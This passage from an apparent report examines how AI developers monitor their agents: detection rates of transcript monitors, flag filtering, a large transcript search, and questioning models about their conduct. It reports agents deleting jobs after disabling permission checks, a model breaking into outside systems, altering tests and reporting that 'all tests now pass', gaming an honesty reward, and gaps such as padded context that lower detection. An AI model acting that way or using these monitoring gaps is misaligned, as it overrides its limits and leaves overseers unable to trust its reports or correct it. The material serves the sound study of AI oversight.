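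In the April report, the response-only monitor flagged 96% of reasoning from a set of stealthy sabotage attempts, 72% of synthetic misaligned reasoning and 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. The monitor that also reads the request caught 87% of cases on a difficult benchmark. It caught 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless text came before the misaligned behaviour, and 32% when another 200,000 tokens followed it. The 32% figure probably understates detection in real use, where the monitor runs many times during a long job.

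A flag does not guarantee that a person will read the transcript. A further filter discards about 95% of flags from the monitor that reads requests and responses, and researchers examine around 50 cases a week across both monitors. When Anthropic mixed five transcripts from a staff exercise into a day's traffic, four reached the end of the process. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the filter prioritises catastrophic risks. A flag for an altered test would probably not reach a researcher either.

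Anthropic argues that later review would still reveal a dangerous model because such a model would probably misbehave more than once. If it misbehaves independently with probability p at each of n opportunities, the chance that it does so exactly once is

n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

For large n, the chance that the model misbehaves exactly once is at most about 37%, which occurs at p = 1/n. The other 63% is then split between never misbehaving (37%) and misbehaving at least twice (26%). Once the model has misbehaved, there is a 58% chance that it will not do so again, so a monitor may get only one chance to catch rare misbehaviour.

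Gaps in monitoring can also prevent a later investigation. In one case in the August report, Anthropic was not logging an employee's AI use when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

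### Searching 481 million transcripts

After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched old transcripts for others like them. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which staff thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. It missed a group of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, and identified a fourth incident from January. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task.

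Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from training, testing and other internal use, and published the results in September. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed all of them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. Even a 0.1% false positive rate in the second stage would have left people with about 9,200 false alarms.

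Finding all four incidents again is encouraging but doesn't show that the search catches nearly all such incidents. A method that catches only half of them would find all four 6% of the time, and staff already knew what these incidents looked like. The search also selected transcripts by internet access. It could have missed millions of altered tests, because an agent can alter a test without going online.

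Anthropic's review of its training data suggests that such cases are more common. An automated classifier looked for episodes in which a model recognised a rule and then justified not following it. It flagged 2.0% of Mythos 5's episodes late in training. The most common excuse across the flagged episodes, at 42%, was that the tests would not check for the violation.

### What the final report is worth

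The agent's report, "I fixed the date handling, and all tests now pass", is half true, because the tests do pass. A monitor that reads only this report has no reason for suspicion. A monitor that also reads the agent's tool calls can see that the agent edited the tests without mentioning it, which is suspicious because an agent that believed the tests were wrong would normally have told the user. The operator can also run the original tests on the new code. If they still fail, either the code or the tests are wrong, and a person can check which.

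Final answers often omit information that appears in the reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* gives several examples in which a cue in the request influenced a small model's answer. As the researchers increased the number of passes through the model's layers, the reasoning still mentioned the cue, but the final answer became shorter and left it out, even though they had asked for a brief explanation.

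Asking the model about its behaviour helps monitors somewhat. In OpenAI's experiments, researchers followed a response with questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while the model still had its earlier reasoning in context. Monitors improved more when they could read the new reasoning than when they could read only the new answer. OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming in their answers. The results are preliminary, and the researchers tried only a few kinds of question. Like Anthropic's self-assessment for misuse, the method can be used after the response is complete.

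OpenAI compares these questions to confessions, a method in which developers train a model to report its own failings. Developers have to reward these reports for accuracy. A model rewarded for reporting good work has an incentive to do so whether or not the work was good. Rewarding a model for sounding candid can also go wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of Mythos Preview's training, partly because the model was exploiting a reward for honesty by adding disclaimers and caveats. If the coding agent ended every report with "some tests may not reflect the intended behaviour", the warning would not help a monitor distinguish good runs from bad ones.

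An admission is usually stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose the coding agent, when asked, admits to hiding a bug in 60% of the runs where it hid one and in 1% of the runs where it didn't. An admission raises the probability of a hidden bug from 2% to 55%, which is enough to justify checking the code. A denial lowers it only to 0.8%, and the agent would deny hiding 8 of the 20 bugs. How a question is asked can also change the answer. Mythos 5's answers about its attack were inconsistent, and it was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see what it wrote.
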